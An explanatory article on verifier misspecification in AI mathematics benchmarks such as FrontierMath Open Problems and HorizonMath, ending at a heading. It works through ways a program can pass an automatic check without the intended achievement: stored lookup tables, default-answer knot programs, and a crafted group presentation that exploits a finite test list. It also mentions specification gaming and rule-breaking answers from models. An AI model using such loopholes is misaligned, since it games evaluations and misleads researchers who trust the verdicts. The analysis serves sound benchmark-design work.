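# Verifier misspecification: when an AI solution passes an automatic check but misses the intended achievement

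## What is verifier misspecification?

Verifier misspecification is a fault in a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects proposed solutions without human judgement. The verifier is meant to recognise a certain achievement, but it accepts solutions that don't achieve it or rejects ones that do. The fault has mattered more since AI systems began to answer unsolved mathematical questions, because people who rely on a verifier may never read the answer closely. It also arises in formal proofs, prize problems and software tests.

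Suppose a mathematician wants a general method that takes any positive whole number n and returns a prime with n digits. She writes a verifier that runs a submitted program for every n from 1 to 50 and checks that each output is prime and has n digits. Somebody submits a program that looks up the answer in a table of fifty primes, one of each length. The verifier accepts it because all fifty outputs are correct, but the program contains no general method and has no answer for n = 51. A second program starts at the smallest n-digit number and tests each number in turn until it finds a prime. This program works for every n, but the verifier gives it the same verdict as the table.

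The verifier tested all fifty outputs correctly, but the mathematician was wrong to assume that only a general method could get all fifty right. The intended achievement is what she wanted an accepted solution to show, whether a result, a method or an insight, and her verifier could not test for it directly.

The name comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. In January 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, each with its own verifier. An appendix to the launch post, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, defines verifier misspecification as the case where a verifier passes an AI system's answer that falls short of the "broader conceptual achievement" the problem's contributor meant it to detect. In simple cases the verifier has a bug, while in more complex ones a solution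 may have been harder to verify than the mathematician first believed. The prime table is a case of the second kind, because the verifier's code has no bug and the mathematician needs a different test. Epoch AI promised to report any such cases and to fix the verifiers when possible. It did so before any of the problems had been solved, so that if it later objected to an answer, it would not seem to be changing the standard after the fact.

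That definition covers only cases where a verifier accepts a bad solution. The term is more useful if defined slightly more broadly, as any mismatch between what a verifier accepts and the intended achievement, because rejecting a good solution is the same kind of fault.

### Why a program does the grading

An unsolved problem has no known answer to check a solution against, so traditionally an expert reads a paper written in ordinary mathematical prose. This works but takes a great deal of effort. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the effort required in the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions their contributors had not yet published. Four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and a pool of thirty expert referees graded them, with two or three referees per submission. Grading another system would take the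 same effort again. Epoch AI judged in January 2026 that it could not rely on AI to do such grading for advanced material.

Benchmark builders look for problems with a generator–verifier gap, meaning problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. In factoring, for example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number may be infeasible, but a proposed pair can be checked quickly by multiplying them. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, built their benchmark HorizonMath on this gap. It has 113 problems, most of them unsolved, with public checking programs for all of them. Open Problems is based on the same idea.

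The gap between what is checked and what is intended makes automatic grading possible, but it also creates a risk of misspecification. For example, one of the launch problems is to find a polynomial with a certain rare property. According to Epoch AI, the problem is meaningful to mathematicians because finding the polynomial appears to require a conceptual approach. The verifier checks only the polynomial, so we can infer a conceptual approach from a correct answer only if the setter hasn't overlooked an easier route. Nobody can be sure of that for an unsolved problem, since nobody has seen a solution.

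The approach has other limits. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems have no generator–verifier gap, because they call for a proof of a general statement and not for an object that a program could examine. The check also tends to work in only one direction. A program can confirm that an object has the required property but not that no such object exists, so if none exists, no submission can pass. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* puts the share of unsolvable problems in the benchmark at very likely 10 per cent or more, and "probably (hopefully)" under 40 per cent. If mathematicians come to accept an ordinary proof that the object does not exist, Epoch marks the problem as solved by AI if AI did most of the work, and removes it if people did.

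### Five kinds of check

How far a verdict falls short of the intended achievement depends on what the program tests. An exact object is the simplest thing to test. The polynomial just mentioned must have the Mathieu group M23 as its Galois group. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the permutations of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them with rational coefficients, so it describes the polynomial's symmetry. M23 consists of 10,200,960 permutations of 23 things. It is one of the 26 "sporadic" simple groups, which belong to no infinite family, and until August 2026 it was the only one that nobody had realised as a Galois group over the rational numbers. The prompt in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* specifies degree 23 and integer coefficients of fewer than 100 digits.

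Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, printed such a polynomial and certified it with Magma, a computer algebra system. The certificate covers the polynomial but not the method used to find it. They computed seven candidate curves numerically without controlling the errors, guessed exact values from the digits, and only then checked the result rigorously with algebra. The construction succeeded because one of the seven curves turned out to be defined over the rational numbers, although one might have expected the symmetries of the algebraic numbers to mix all seven together. Huang and colleagues write that they have no conceptual explanation for this. This doesn't cast doubt on the polynomial, but it does mean that even a fully certified object, found by a published method, can leave unexplained why the method worked.

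The Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a starker case. It is a square array with 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two different rows agree in exactly 334 places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the array but only 222,778 pairs of rows to compare, which illustrates how wide a generator–verifier gap can be. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest order for which nobody knew of such a matrix (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026, *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*). On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues announced one, along with matrices for the eleven other orders below 2000 for which none was known. Twenty lines of Python are enough to check the claim, and Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, reports checking it on a phone.

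The announcement consisted of one long string of signs and a short program to unpack it, and did not describe the method. Egan and colleagues worked backwards from the matrices. At order 668 they recovered the layout, which was four sequences of 166 signs each, placed in a known pattern with a border four entries wide. The search was harder to reconstruct. Five of the other matrices bear statistical traces of a search confined to unusually regular sequences, but the one of order 668 does not. The verifier was entirely right if the setter wanted only the matrix, but a setter who wanted a technique that others could apply to the next open order has only the matrix's 446,224 signs and a partial reconstruction of how it was found. The missing method was the one criticism of the announcement that Nechita found convincing.

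Many problems require a solution for every positive integer, and no program can check them all. The usual workaround is to ask for an algorithm and run it on a challenge set, a finite list of cases. Epoch AI picks cases for which nobody knows a construction and which are too large for plain search, and describes success on them as strong evidence of a general solution. Cases off the list still go unchecked. The prime table exploits this gap, and the same shortcut is tempting on real research problems. Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* concerns the graph B_n, which consists of n triangles that share an edge, like pages on a spine. The task is to find an algorithm that, for every n, produces a graph on 4n − 2 vertices that contains no B_(n−1) and whose complement (the graph with edges and non-edges swapped) contains no B_n. In May 2026 the benchmark's maintainers reported AI-elicited results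 that covered two new infinite families of n and used a search program to cover every remaining n up to 56. Together, these results would have passed a challenge set that stopped at 56. In September Epoch AI still listed the problem as unsolved, because it wants a construction for all n. Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One* similarly warned that a collection of ad hoc approaches might pass a hidden set of knots.

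Some verifiers require a program to solve a set of challenges within a time limit. Epoch AI gives the example of factoring certain integers above a certain size, which mathematicians believe is impossible in the time allowed without a general breakthrough. A pass shows that the program factored those integers, but concluding that it embodies a breakthrough depends on that belief being correct. Epoch knowingly allows such verifiers as strong numerical evidence short of proof. It says it tuned them so that a pass almost certainly means the solution is "somehow interesting", which is a weaker standard than "solved".

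A numerical match is the third kind of check. The answer is an exact formula for a constant, and the verifier evaluates the formula and compares it with a reference value computed by other means. HorizonMath requires agreement to 20 decimal digits, or to as many as the reference has if that is fewer. One of its problems asks for a closed form of an integral whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro answered Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. Wang and colleagues found agreement to 140 digits and also give a derivation. They describe a matching formula without a derivation as a strong conjecture.

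An answer can also match the digits without being a formula in the intended sense. A program that integrates numerically and returns the decimals will match perfectly, but it has discovered nothing. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to screen out answers that use forbidden operations before the numerical test. GPT-5.4 Pro produced 43 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules, and eight that passed every check. Five of those eight were on calibration problems that people had already solved.

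For some problems, the verifier accepts any solution that beats a published record. In one HorizonMath task, the solver must find seven rows of six whole numbers, each row rising from 0, such that no difference between two numbers in the same row occurs twice anywhere in the array. The goal is to keep the largest number small. The published record is 112, so a valid array whose largest number is 111 passes. The verifier can prove that the array is valid and beats the record, but not that the record was hard to beat, which depends on how many people had seriously tried. Epoch AI handles this by choosing records that have already received significant effort, marking the problem solved after the first improvement, and promising to say openly if an AI system merely found something simple that everyone had missed.

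An automatic check can also score a program when the intended achievement is a theorem. The task in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* was to improve a known lower bound on a sequence H(n) by a constant factor and demonstrate the improvement with an algorithm. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price first obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro with a written argument, and the mathematician who had contributed the problem confirmed it. Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then passed in Epoch's own test set-up, but Epoch did not check whether they could also prove the general result. Unlike the first solution, which comes with a theorem, these later passes show only that the models' programs did well enough on the cases that were run.

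The last kind of check, a formal proof, removes most of these worries. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. In September 2026 Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom released a benchmark of 68 conjectures from the collection of Erdős problems, questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. To pass, a system must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so it can solve a problem even if the conjecture is false. The check covers the general claim rather than a finite list of cases. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, one still has to trust the kernel, as well as a program called Comparator, which confirms that the submission proves the identical statement, and the sandbox in which Comparator runs.

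But Comparator compares one formal statement with another, and neither program can check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician had in mind. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) says that we can be confident in an accepted proof if the formal statement is correct, and that there may be errors in the 18 statements Epoch AI had AI systems write. A proof also isn't guaranteed to contain new ideas. Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, but he and Adamczewski acknowledge that some may have surprisingly simple answers.

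### False accepts and false rejects

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is a solution that it passes although the solution is not the intended achievement. A false reject is a solution that it fails although the solution is the intended achievement. Adamczewski and Bloom call them false positives and false negatives. For the primes, with a limit of one minute per output added to the rules, the possibilities look like this:

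| | Is the intended achievement | Is not the intended achievement |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | Correct accept: a general method that finds all fifty primes in time | False accept: the table of fifty stored primes |
| **Verifier rejects** | False reject: a general method that needs 70 seconds at n = 50 | Correct reject: a program that returns a composite number |

False rejects often come from limits that the setter added for practical reasons. A polynomial with Galois group M23 and one coefficient of 120 digits would settle the mathematical question but break the benchmark's rules. The limit did no harm in this case, since the largest coefficient in the polynomial quoted above has fourteen digits. False rejects can also come from a checking program that handles only some forms of correct answer. According to a June 2026 entry in the benchmark's change log, on the main page of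 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the verifier for a problem about surfaces with many singular points had to be modified before it could handle one of the methods described in the prompt. A month later Epoch AI removed that problem and the one about knots because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". This wording suggests that false rejects were at least part of the problem.

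A verifier that requires a formal proof can also reject correct solutions. A model may have a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on a standard theorem that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points in the plane, with an 18-page prose proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. A verifier that accepts only Lean would have rejected the prose proof. Whether that counts as a false reject depends on the intended achievement, and it does if the aim was to measure mathematical ability.

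Making a check stricter reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. The screening model in HorizonMath is meant to prevent false accepts, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle loopholes and also reject legitimate but unusual constructions. False accepts are more likely to be noticed, because an accepted solution to a famous problem attracts readers and a rejected submission does not. Epoch AI also adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Known cases therefore probably give a better estimate of how often false accepts happen than of how often false rejects do.

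### What the term leaves out

Verifier misspecification was one of five caveats that Epoch AI listed at the launch. The other four can apply even when the verifier works perfectly. The first is collaboration. If an AI system works out some examples and a person generalises from them, the solution may be complete but be weak evidence of what the system can do alone. The second is prior art, since an existing result, unknown to the mathematicians who tried the problem, may already have contained most of the solution. The third is conventional computing power. A company might use a month of supercomputer time on a well-designed search and need less insight than anyone expected. The fourth, sample bias, applies to the benchmark as a whole. AI systems may be unusually good at the sort of mathematics that programs can check, in which case progress on it would carry over poorly to the rest of mathematics.

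Collaboration and prior art are questions of credit, which verifiers are not meant to settle. A verifier accepts the same polynomial whoever found it, so Epoch had to use other means to decide to mark the M23 problem as solved by humans and, provisionally, the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. Computing power is harder to separate from misspecification. If a brute-force search had found the M23 polynomial, the polynomial would still show that M23 is a Galois group over the rational numbers, which answers the question as mathematicians state it. On that reading, the acceptance is correct and the caveat is only about how clever the AI system was. But Epoch's definition refers to a broader conceptual achievement, and if the contributor wanted that, the same polynomial is a false accept. The prime table is not ambiguous in this way, because it does not answer even the literal question. When a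 problem asks for an exact object, someone has to write down beforehand whether the goal is the object or the insight.

Verifier misspecification overlaps with specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. Misspecification, however, is a property of the check rather than of the system's behaviour. The prime verifier was misspecified before anyone submitted anything to it, and its flaw is the same whether the person who sent in the table was cheating or had misread the task and thought the mathematician wanted a table. A model that deliberately looks for flaws will find more of them, and Epoch AI said it avoided Lean at first partly because it feared obscure bugs that models could exploit. Wang and colleagues note that the GPT models, which had the most rule-breaking numerical matches, also attempted more of the problems, which would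 produce more such matches even if no model set out to cheat.

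## When does passing test cases show that a general method exists?

When a verifier runs a program on a challenge set, people have to infer how the program would do on other cases. The inference is sound if a program without a general method would almost certainly have failed, so we need to know what other programs could have passed. Three problems from the January 2026 launch of FrontierMath: Open Problems show how hard that is to judge. One requires yes-or-no answers about knots, one requires a graph for every whole number, and one requires surfaces with more and more singular points.

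### Untying a knot with one crossing change

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a piece of string with its ends glued together. A loop that you can work into a plain circle without cutting it is the unknot. Mathematicians draw a knot as a diagram, a flat curve that shows which strand passes over the other at each crossing. A crossing change swaps which strand is on top. The unknotting number is the smallest number of crossing changes that turns some diagram of the knot into a diagram of the unknot. The trefoil, the simplest knot other than the unknot, has unknotting number one, because changing any of the three crossings in its usual diagram unties it.

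For a single diagram, it is easy to check whether changing one crossing unties the knot, as *Links with splitting number one* (2018) points out. You can change each crossing in turn and apply one of the known algorithms for recognising the unknot, the first of which Wolfgang Haken published in 1961. But every knot has infinitely many diagrams, and a crossing that unties it may appear only in some of them. *Alternating knots with unknotting number one* (2013) mentions 14-crossing knots that one crossing change can untie, although some of their simplest diagrams contain no such crossing. According to Epoch AI's write-up of the problem, *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one*, there is no obvious limit on how complicated a diagram one might need.

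A computer can therefore confirm a "yes" by searching ever larger diagrams until it finds the crossing, but if the answer is "no", the search never stops. A complete algorithm must also establish every "no", and according to the write-up, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. Mathematicians have found algorithms for some special classes of knots. An alternating knot has a diagram in which the string passes alternately over and under. If one crossing change can untie such a knot, every alternating diagram of it contains a crossing that does so, and checking one of these diagrams is enough. *Knots with unknotting number 1 and essential Conway spheres* gives an algorithm for another class, the "large algebraic" knots.

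Epoch AI asked for a program that takes any knot diagram and returns True exactly when the knot has unknotting number one. The verifier ran the program on 300 hidden diagrams of at most 100 crossings, all of knots with known unknotting numbers of 0, 1 or 2. The program had to classify all of them correctly within an hour, an average of 12 seconds each. Epoch AI hoped that a perfect score would indicate a conceptual breakthrough. It warned that a collection of ad hoc methods might pass instead, in which case it might repair the problem by generating harder examples.

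### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose the 300 knots are a random sample from a larger population, and a program has the same chance of being right about each, independently of the others. A program that is right 99 per cent of the time then gets a perfect score with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The table gives this chance for several levels of accuracy. The last column allows for four attempts, since Epoch AI runs each model on each problem four times. It assumes that the four programs make mistakes independently.

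| Accuracy on one knot | Chance that one program scores 300 out of 300 | Chance that at least one of four does |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 99.5% |

The 99 per cent row also gives the standard statistical bound. After a perfect score from a single program, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 knots. No number of knots lowers it to zero, but a solution must have no errors, since a program that is wrong about one knot in ten thousand does not decide the question.

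Assuming that the test cases are independent also tends to overstate what a perfect score shows. If the setter used ten recipes to generate the diagrams, thirty from each, and a program gets either all or none of a recipe's knots right, the verifier has in effect only ten independent cases. A perfect score then shows only that the program probably fails on fewer than 26 per cent of such recipes. Even if the cases were independent, the bound would apply only to knots sampled in the same way as the test set, and not to diagrams with 500 crossings or knots with unknotting number three.

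Requiring a perfect score can also make a correct program fail, because the setter's answers may contain errors. If each of the 300 answers had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a correct program would have a 26 per cent chance of failing.

### Where the known answers come from

The setter has to know the answers in order to mark them, and this restricts the challenge set more than its size does.

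Knots with unknotting number one are easy to make. You take the unknot, tangle its diagram, change one crossing, tangle it again, and use existing software to check that the result is not the unknot. You then know that the knot has unknotting number one, even though someone who sees only the final diagram may have no practical way to find the crossing to change.

Knots with unknotting number two are harder to supply. Making two crossing changes in the same way shows that the number is at most two, but the setter must also prove that it isn't one. The proof usually relies on an invariant, a quantity that is the same for every diagram of a knot. *Gordian Distance and Complete Alexander Neighbors* (2022) uses the determinant, a whole number that a computer can quickly calculate from a diagram. The knot 11n162 has determinant 55, and one crossing change turns it into a knot with determinant 23.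 If 11n162 had unknotting number one, then either 23 or −23 would leave the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by 55. Neither does, so its unknotting number is greater than one. A short program can apply this test to a whole table of knots by changing each crossing in turn and checking whether the new determinant rules out unknotting number one.

Consider a program that returns False for the unknot, False whenever one of the published tests of this kind rules out unknotting number one, and True for everything else. It is right about every knot with unknotting number one, because a valid test never rules those out. It is also right about every knot with unknotting number two if its collection includes the test that the setter relied on. With a large enough collection and fast enough code, it scores 300 out of 300. But a result of True means only that no test in its collection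 rules out unknotting number one. The program will be wrong about every knot whose unknotting number is higher than one but which existing methods cannot settle, and mathematicians need a new algorithm for those knots.

Such knots can be small. According to *Unknotting genus one knots* (2008), the unknotting number of 8₁₀, a knot with only eight crossings, was unknown for many years. Peter Ozsváth and Zoltán Szabó then proved that it is two, using an elaborate modern invariant called Heegaard Floer homology. Before their proof, a program like the one above would have wrongly returned True for 8₁₀, and no verifier could have caught the mistake, because no one setting the challenge would have known the correct answer.

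For the same reason, harder examples would have helped less than one might hope. The program returns True by default, so it gets the "yes" cases right however tangled the setter makes them, and she can only include "no" cases that existing proofs can settle. Requiring a program to supply the untying crossing change whenever it returns True would help more, because a default answer would then receive no credit.

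A program that collected every known test and ran each in seconds on a diagram with 100 crossings would be a real feat, and knot theorists might well want it. It still wouldn't be the algorithm they asked for, and it would leave open whether such an algorithm exists.

When Epoch AI removed the problem on 31 July 2026 over the verifier's fidelity, it did not say whether it was worried about accepting wrong programs or rejecting right ones. The design allowed both errors. According to the write-up, the goal was any algorithm, however slow, but one that needed a year for each knot would fail the one-hour limit even though it would be a major result in topology.

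### Filling in the book Ramsey numbers

When a program returns only True or False, the verifier can only check whether the answer matches the setter's. In the second problem the program has to return a graph, which the verifier can check directly.

Draw N points, join every pair with a line, and colour each line red or blue. Dai and Lin (2026), in *Book Ramsey numbers via algebraic constructions*, define the book Ramsey number R(B_m, B_n) as the smallest N for which every such colouring contains a red B_m or a blue B_n, where B_n is the book of n triangles with a common edge. In 1978 Cecil Rousseau and John Sheehan proved that R(B_(n−1), B_n) is at most 4n − 1 for every n. To show that it equals 4n − 1 for a particular n, it is enough to find one colouring on 4n − 2 points with no red B_(n−1) and no blue B_n. The task describes this colouring as a graph whose edges are the red lines and whose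 missing edges are the blue ones.

For n = 2 we need six points. We split them into two groups of three and join each point to all three points in the other group. The edges form no triangle, so there is no B₁. The missing edges form two separate triangles, so no two triangles share an edge and there is no B₂. Therefore R(B₁, B₂) = 7.

Checking a larger graph is just as mechanical. For each joined pair of points, the verifier checks that at most n − 2 points are joined to both. For each unjoined pair, it checks that at most n − 1 points are joined to neither. At n = 100 the graph has 398 points and 79,003 pairs, which a laptop can handle easily. Because the upper bound is a theorem, a graph that passes proves the exact value for that n. The only doubtful step is inferring that the result holds for all the values of n that weren't checked.

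William Wesley had taken part of that step before the benchmark existed. His paper *Lower Bounds for Book Ramsey Numbers* (2024) establishes the value 4n − 1 for all n up to 20, and also whenever 2n − 1 is a prime power that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. By the time the problem went into the benchmark, the first range had reached 21. The second result shows what a general method looks like, at least for part of the problem. When p = 2n − 1 is a prime of this kind, the points are two copies of the numbers from 0 to p − 1. Within the first copy, two numbers are joined if their difference leaves the same remainder as a nonzero perfect square when divided by p. Within the second copy, and between the two copies, two numbers are joined if their difference does not leave the remainder of any perfect square. For n = 3 this gives ten points, each with four neighbours. Standard facts about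 squares give the counts for every pair of points, so we know that the rule works for every prime of this kind, however large, without running anything.

A method can cover infinitely many values of n and still miss most values. Wesley's family includes 28 values of n up to 100, all odd, and the proportion it includes falls towards zero as n grows. The family and the range up to 21 together leave 59 values between 22 and 100 without a construction.

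The prompt requires a program to return its graph within one minute for any n up to 100. If the challenge set stays within that range, a program could pass by looking up stored graphs in a table, as with the primes. Storing one graph for each n takes about 330 kilobytes. The verifier therefore works only if the table is hard to fill, which means that search must remain unable to find the graphs for some values of n.

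Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs* estimated that an expert could extend the existing computations to about n = 30 with days to weeks of computing, but the results reported in May 2026 covered every n up to 56. David Turturean obtained them using GPT-5.2 Pro and later GPT-5.4 Pro for the mathematics and Claude Code for the programming. They included two new infinite families, which Epoch AI noted build on constructions from the mathematical literature. In June a system from the company Dualverse AI appeared to have found another infinite family. In July Liam Price obtained a graph for n = 70 from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Two weeks later the developers of Station, also a Dualverse AI system, reported one more infinite family, which includes 70, 106, 142, 154, 166 and 190, along with an improved search that found graphs for 86, 127 and 233. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended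 Scientific Discovery?*, describe Station as an environment in which several AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers.

Searches can reach such large values because they do not consider every graph. Many of the known examples are "2-block circulant", meaning that the points sit in two rings of 2n − 1, and whether two points are joined depends only on which rings they are in and how far apart they are around the ring. At n = 100 this leaves 397 yes-or-no choices instead of 79,003. So when an n is too large for plain search, that is little evidence that a search through well-chosen graphs will fail there.

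Each of these results is a proof for the values of n it covers, and mathematicians had wanted more such data. However, the families and single cases together still do not give a construction for all n.

A program that tries every possible graph on 4n − 2 points is a general method in one sense, because it will find a suitable graph for any n that has one. The time limit rules this program out, but a clever search differs from it only in speed. Unlike Wesley's family, neither gives a reason to believe that a suitable graph exists for the next n. The proof requested in the problem's write-up must cover every n.

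The closely related numbers R(B_n, B_n) give some reason for caution about the pattern in R(B_(n−1), B_n). Rousseau and Sheehan's upper bound for R(B_n, B_n) is 4n + 2, and it is exact whenever 4n + 1 is a prime power. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, 4n + 1 is 5, 9, 13 and 17, which are all prime powers, so the bound is exact in all four cases. At n = 5, however, the true value is 21, not 22. Dai and Lin also prove that R(B_(n−2), B_n) is at most 4n − 3 for every n from 3 upwards except n = 6, where it is 22 instead of 21 or less. The evidence for R(B_(n−1), B_n) is much better than four cases, and the pattern probably does continue. But if it broke somewhere, a program could pass on a challenge set that didn't include the exception, even though the general construction that the setter wanted did not exist.

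### Asking for more and more singular points

The people who set the third problem planned to keep raising the target instead of relying on a single round of tests. The problem concerns del Pezzo surfaces, one of the basic types from which geometers build more complicated shapes defined by polynomial equations. The surfaces may have singular points, where they are not smooth, like the tip of a cone, but only mild ones, which specialists call klt. They must also meet a technical condition, Picard number 1. The problem replaces ordinary numbers with a number system of characteristic 3, in which 1 + 1 + 1 = 0.

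Over the complex numbers, such a surface has at most four singular points. Keel and McKernan's *Rational Curves on Quasi-Projective Surfaces* proves that there is no limit in characteristic 2, using a step that can be repeated any number of times. Each repetition adds two singular points and a final step adds one, so k repetitions give 2k + 1. In characteristic 3 the record is seven, but the mathematician who contributed the problem believes that arbitrarily many are possible there too, according to Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities*.

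The prompt requires a surface with at least eight singular points. If an AI system found one, Epoch AI planned to ask for a surface with more, and to keep raising the number after each success. It expected that a system that passed ten times would have a general family of constructions. This is a better plan than asking once, because isolated tricks should run out as the numbers rise. But each new target only has to exceed the last answer, so a system could pass ten times with separately found surfaces that have 8, 9, 10 and so on up to 17 singular points, even if 17 is the maximum. Asking for a thousand points at the start would be a more direct test for a repeatable step.

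The verifier also had to be able to read the answers, so the prompt gave three permitted forms. One of them, Method A, starts from a smooth surface defined by two quadratic equations in five coordinates and folds it in two with a symmetry that changes the signs of some coordinates. The folded surface's singular points come from the points that the symmetry leaves in place. The prompt requires those points to be isolated, which is possible only if the symmetry changes two or three signs, and each point then lies on a plane or a line. Two quadratic equations have at most four isolated common solutions on a plane and two on a line, so Method A, as the prompt describes it, gives at most six singular points, too few for a solution. Epoch AI's original write-up, *KLT del Pezzo Surface in Characteristic 3*, allowed larger groups of symmetries, but the prompt allows only this one kind.

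Method B describes the surface by equations in a space whose coordinates carry different weights. Method C starts from a simple smooth surface, replaces chosen points with curves, and then shrinks chains of curves so that each chain becomes one singular point. According to the write-up, mathematicians used Method C to build the example with seven. It is also the one method that the verifier could not yet handle in June 2026, and Epoch AI did not explain why.

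A submission by Method C lists the chains, with one number for each curve. *Classification of del Pezzo surfaces of rank one* (Palka and Pełka, 2024) describes a surface in characteristic 3 with seven singular points, which would be listed as [2, 2] four times, then [5], [3] and [2]. Anybody can add an eighth chain to this list, but there may be no surface that contains all eight. The write-up mentions a tool that uses the chains to check that the singular points are mild and to compute the Picard number. A check that did only this could accept a list that corresponds to no surface. Proving that a surface exists is often the hard part. Palka and Pełka remark that even after a broad classification in most characteristics, it is still not easy to tell whether a surface with given singular points exists.

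Epoch AI removed the problem on the same day as the knot problem and gave the same reason, again without saying which kind of error it meant.

The problem may have no solution. Palka and Pełka announced that seven singular points is the maximum in characteristic 3 and promised a proof in a later article. They also point to a surface in characteristic 5 with five singular points, although the problem's page gives four as the limit in every characteristic above 3. The next instalment, *Classification of del Pezzo surfaces of rank one. III. Height 3* (Palka and Pełka, 2025), adds another surface with seven singular points in characteristic 3 but none with eight, and the classification is not yet complete. At the launch, Epoch AI said there was no reason to believe that any of the problems lacked a solution. The contributor wrote that it would be very surprising if no surface with more than seven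 singular points turned up. If Palka and Pełka are right, a correct verifier would reject every submission, so any surface that passed would reveal a mistake in the verifier.

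## When does a numerical or finite match fall short of a proof?

A constant such as π has infinitely many digits, and a verifier that tests a proposed formula for it can compare only some of them. A formula that matches every digit checked may still differ from the constant at a later digit. Answers about infinite groups carry the same risk. In June 2026, two AI systems produced such answers to one of Epoch AI's open problems, and the verifier accepted both before anyone had a proof.

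### Describing an infinite group

The 2-adic numbers, written Q₂, fill the gaps between the fractions, as the real numbers do, but use a different measure of distance. Two whole numbers are close if a high power of 2 divides their difference, so 1 is closer to 1,025 than to 2. Some equations, such as x² = −1, have no solution in the 2-adic numbers. Adding their solutions produces a larger number system, called an extension. The most regular extensions each have a finite group of symmetries, and the absolute Galois group of Q₂ combines all these groups into one infinite group.

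A presentation describes a group by generators and relations. The generators are a few elements from which you can build all the others, and the relations are equations from which every other equation between the generators follows. For example, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle are generated by a rotation r and a reflection s, with the relations r³ = 1, s² = 1 and srs = r⁻¹. In an infinite group like the one for Q₂, building the other elements also involves taking limits.

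Number theorists had a presentation of the corresponding group for every prime greater than 2, with four generators and one very long relation. They had none for 2, although Jarden and Shusterman (2023) had proved that a finite presentation exists and computed how many generators and relations it needs. The mathematician David Roe contributed this missing case to the benchmark. Epoch AI's write-up, *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, attributes much of the difficulty to a probably messy answer and does not expect the solution to require major conceptual developments. The intended achievement was therefore a correct presentation, however the solver found it.

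### What the verifier can test

You can use a presentation to predict how many extensions of Q₂ have a given finite group G as their Galois group. You count the ways to assign an element of G to each generator so that the relations hold and the assigned elements generate G, then divide by the number of automorphisms of G.

The prompt for the AI systems includes a hint that is simple enough to try by hand. For groups whose size is a power of 2, three generators x, y and z and one relation, x²y³yᶻ = 1, are enough (yᶻ means z⁻¹yz). If G is the group with two elements, there are eight ways to assign its elements to x, y and z. All of them satisfy the relation, and all but the trivial one generate G, so the predicted number of extensions is seven. This is correct, and the seven extensions come from adding a square root of −1, 2, −2, 5, −5, 10 or −10.

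Suppose a solver mistakenly writes x⁴ instead of x². The two-element group still gives seven, so it doesn't reveal the error. The cyclic group with four elements does, because the correct relation predicts 12 extensions and the mistaken one predicts 28. Larger and more complicated groups reveal subtler mistakes.

The verifier is private, but according to Epoch AI's write-up it uses a finite list of finite groups, and comparing counts like these is the natural way to use such a list. The submission format gives a further clue about the list. A relation in the infinite group may need an exponent that is not an ordinary whole number and can be specified only by its remainders on division by every whole number. Nobody can submit infinitely many remainders, so the solver submits only the remainder on division by 85,667,662,080. This number is 2⁸ · 3² · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 · 19 · 23, the smallest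 m such that raising any element of any group on the list to the power m gives the identity, so the remainder is enough to compute powers in those groups.

It follows that no group on the list contains an element of order 25, 27, 29 or 512, since none of these numbers divides 85,667,662,080. A false presentation can exploit this by adding the relation σ⁸⁵⁶⁶⁷⁶⁶²⁰⁸⁰ = 1 to a correct presentation, where σ is the first generator. (The format reduces that exponent to zero, but you can write the relation in two steps, by defining a = σ²⁵⁶ and requiring a³³⁴⁶³⁹³⁰⁵ = 1.) The new relation holds in every group on the list, so a verifier that relied on those groups alone would accept the altered presentation. But that presentation implies that Q₂ has no extension whose symmetries form the cyclic group of order 29, when it has exactly one.

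Nobody would add that relation by accident, and a mistake in a long formula would probably show up in some small group. Still, the example shows the gap between passing the check and having a proof. By a standard theorem, two groups of this type are the same if each is generated by finitely many elements and they have the same finite quotients. Uwe Jannsen proved in 1982 that the group for Q₂ is finitely generated. Agreement on every finite group would therefore be a proof, but the verifier can check only finitely many.

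### From acceptance to proof

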